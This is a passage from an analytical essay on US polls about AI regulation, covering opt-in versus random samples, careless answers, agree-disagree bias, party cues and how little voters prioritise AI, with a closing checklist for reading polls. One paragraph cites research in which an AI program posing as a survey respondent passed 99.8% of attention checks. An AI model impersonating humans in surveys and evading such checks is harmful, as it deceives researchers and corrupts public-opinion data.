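AIPI gets its respondents from Cint, which supplies people from opt-in panels. Fox News (2026) instead selects people at random from a voter file. In April 2026, interviewers spoke to 751 of its 1,001 respondents by phone, and the rest followed a link in a text message. In June, Ipsos (2026) questioned 4,531 adults from its KnowledgePanel, which it recruits from randomly chosen addresses. Randomly selected samples can still be skewed, because most people ignore the call or letter and those who respond may be more interested in politics. But nobody can volunteer, so it is harder for people who take surveys only for the reward to get in.

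*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, a Pew Research Center article (Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter, 2024), describes the problem with volunteers. In one opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. In another, 20% of young adults agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel, 3% of young adults agreed.

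Careless answers can push a result either way. Suppose that 75% of genuine respondents support a rule and that a tenth of the sample isn't reading the questions. If the careless tenth always choose "support", the poll will show about 78% support. If they pick at random from "support", "oppose" and "not sure", it will show about 71%. Habitual yes-saying inflates support for almost anything, including for beating China. Random clicking makes lopsided results look closer and different groups look more alike.

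Differences in sampling may explain why polls disagree about how age affects concern about AI. In AIPI's June survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. But in AP–NORC's September poll, according to Fortune, people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI development than people over 60 were. In December 2025, Fox News also found that voters under 30 were among the groups most likely to prefer a slower pace. AP–NORC and Fox News both select people at random. The polls also asked different questions, and news of the Hugging Face break-in came out after AIPI's survey, so sampling may not be the whole explanation.

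Still, two findings about young people now look less secure: their low support for AIPI's cybersecurity requirements, and the small effect the China argument had on them in McLaughlin's online survey. If many young respondents in those samples answered carelessly, both results would understate how much a message about China affects young voters who are paying attention, because people who don't read a question can't be persuaded by it.

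Pollsters try to catch inattentive respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. Marist throws out anyone who fails, while AIPI keeps them but gives their answers less weight. These checks no longer offer much protection against AI programs. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI program posing as a respondent passed 99.8% of them. No one knows how many such programs have already answered polls about AI.

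AIPI defends its polls by citing a 2023 test in which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording. YouGov got similar results, which is reassuring about AIPI's weighting and choice of panels. But YouGov's respondents are volunteers too, so a fault common to opt-in panels would have affected both surveys.

### Whether sponsors get the answers they want

Sponsors can influence a poll by choosing the questions and by choosing what to publish. ITIF accused Blue Rose of doing both. AIPI printed the full wording and answers for its June survey, so readers can check its interpretation. For instance, its heading "Partisan differences are negligible" appears above an 11-point gap on export controls. But readers can't tell whether a group has commissioned another survey and not published it. Holding back results isn't always suspicious, and Marist openly says that it may keep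 some questions for later.

A sponsor with a cause would be expected to find more support for that cause than a neutral pollster does. On regulation in general, this doesn't seem to have happened:

- In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world, as Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reports. In AIPI's June survey, 69% preferred a focus on safety review and 19% a focus on AI's opportunities.
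- Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.
- In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails.
- In October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found the same level of Republican support for stricter rules as the progressive Navigator Research did.

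Sponsorship therefore can't account for the majorities in favour of regulation. Wording might, because independent pollsters also ask questions that are hard to answer "no" to, such as whether AI should be developed "safely and responsibly".

The independent polls also tend to ask about AI regulation in general. Most of the figures on protecting AI models from foreign theft come from AIPI, which campaigns for caution, so they have had much less outside checking than the figures on general regulation.

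### Agreement by habit and opinions made up on the spot

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, out of politeness, haste or uncertainty. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) reports an experiment that measured it. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. When a third group had to choose between the two, 46% blamed individuals, so the agree–disagree format had added roughly 14 points to that view.

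AIPI's highest figures come from questions of this kind. In June, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that Congress should deal with the risk of losing control, and 82% that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Support was lower, from 59% to 78%, in AIPI's eight questions on federal oversight, which either offered an alternative or asked people to support or oppose a proposal.

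An off switch is an easier idea to like than a federal testing programme, so the lower range isn't a corrected version of the higher one. Even if acquiescence added as much as it did in the crime experiment, more than 70% would still want the off switch. Small differences mean little above 80%, though, and the figures of 86% and 78% don't show that voters want an off switch more than they want mandatory standards. AIPI could learn more by asking half of its sample whether companies should be free to build powerful AI without a guaranteed off switch. If 25% agreed, the true level of support would be below 86%.

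People also answer poll questions with opinions they have only just formed. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third of respondents took a position on it. Many probably guessed from the name what the law might do and answered on that basis. Likewise, a voter who has never thought about model weights can gather from a question that a proposal is meant to stop foreign theft, and support it for that reason.

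*Trump and AI*, the September survey of likely voters, suggests that many people lack a view on AI policy. 29% were unsure about Trump's AI policy, compared with 2% who were unsure about his performance as president. Views of the technology itself have also moved quickly. In July 2025, 48% of voters told RMG that programs such as ChatGPT were good for America and 28% that they were bad; by March 2026, it was 39% each. Some of that change may be a sensible response to events, but opinions that move so far in eight months could move again during a well-funded campaign about China.

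Weak opinions are therefore a problem for both sides, because they let advocates report very high agreement with AI rules and opponents report large shifts in opinion once people hear the case for developing AI quickly.

### Whether opinion is starting to follow party

People who know little about an issue often take their position from signals given by politicians they trust, which political scientists call party cues. On China, the obvious Republican cue is Trump's argument that slowing AI would give China an advantage.

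Republicans are hearing conflicting messages about AI. Heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown, and 69% of respondents to the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed that news. Trump ally Steve Bannon wants federal action on AI. Trump himself announced an understanding with technology leaders on voluntary safeguards and called it "morally binding", according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

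In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most Republican voters supported stricter government regulation of AI, although Trump prefers light rules. The Taiwanese site Yam News reports that support was 61% among Republican voters and 80% among Democratic voters. A third of Republicans said the administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. The parties were further apart on limiting data centre construction, which 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported.

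In November, 26% of registered voters approved of Trump's handling of AI and 56% disapproved. His overall approval among adults that month was 32%, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Cost-of-Living Approval Stands at 21% in Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2026). The two figures cover different groups, so the six-point gap is only weak evidence that some of his supporters reject his AI policy or have no view of it. *Trump and AI* provides a better comparison because the same people answered both questions. In that poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump as president and 40% approved of his AI policy, while 4% of Democrats approved of each.

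Democrats seem to judge Trump's AI policy much as they judge Trump, while many Republicans haven't made up their minds, so Republican support for AI rules could fall if he keeps linking AI to China. He would probably have less influence on other voters, since only 34% approved of his China policy in the September Quinnipiac poll.

It is too early to say that this is happening. Democrats favour more regulation in many areas, so a 19-point gap could exist without anyone following a cue on AI. The October question was about regulation and the November question was about Trump, so the two polls can't show a trend. To show one, a pollster would have to repeat the same question about regulation and publish the answers by party each time.

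University research suggests that AI is still less partisan than most issues. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded from a national survey that AI was not polarised, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to look after the public's interests. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas, and AI regulation divided people notably less than the others.

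### Why a majority may not produce a law

Voters can support a rule without caring much whether it is adopted. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country and 4% put it first or second, while 46% put the cost of living first or second. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) gives almost the same figures, with AI at 2% and 4%.

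AI looks far more important when a poll asks about it directly. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters called it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But voters can say that about any number of issues, and when asked to name one or two, they mostly choose something other than AI. On election day in November 2026, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Republicans lost both chambers of Congress that day, but those priorities make it hard to read the result as a demand for AI rules.

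Voters are also split on which party to trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in the New York Times/Siena poll of September 2026, 42% trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. AI was the only issue on which Republicans led. A Quinnipiac poll of registered voters published two weeks later had very different results on AI.

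| Which party voters preferred on | New York Times/Siena | Quinnipiac | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | Democrats by 7 | Democrats by 6 | 1 |
| Immigration | Democrats by 7 | Democrats by 3 | 4 |
| The cost of living | Democrats by 8 | Democrats by 13 | 5 |
| AI | Republicans by 2 | Democrats by 13 | 15 |

The two polls agree fairly well on the older issues, so a difference in their samples is unlikely to explain all of the gap on AI. Many people probably had no firm answer. In the Quinnipiac poll, 16% gave no opinion on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the six other issues. Another 13% volunteered that there was no difference between the parties on AI. In July, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

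A member of Congress who votes against a popular AI bill therefore runs little risk at present. Congressional staff seem to know this. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of senior staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. As of October, Congress had passed no law regulating AI.

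This favours those who use China to argue against rules. They don't have to win over the public if they can persuade a few committee chairs, because voters are unlikely to punish the chairs for it. For advocates of safety rules, raising support from 70% to 75% with a better message may matter less than finding people who would change their vote over the issue. Such voters may become more common. In AIPI's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, and data centres have already made it one in some places. A separate poll cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) found that 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

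### A checklist for reading a poll about AI and China

- Read the exact question. If it gives a reason for the policy, such as stopping Chinese theft, the result measures support for the policy and the reason together.
- See what people had to give up by choosing each answer, and whether they could say they weren't sure.
- Find out whether the pollster selected people at random or used volunteers. With volunteers, be especially careful about results for people under 30.
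- Divide 98 by the square root of the sample size. If the reported margin of error is no larger than the answer, the pollster has probably ignored the effect of weighting.
- In a poll of about 1,000 people, don't make much of a gap between the parties of less than ten points.
- If more than 80% agree with a statement, look for a poll that offered a choice between that statement and its opposite.
- Look up who paid, then look for a similar question from a news organisation or university.
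- If someone says that a message changed people's minds, check that a comparison group didn't hear it.
- Before predicting a new law, check how many voters name AI among their most important issues.
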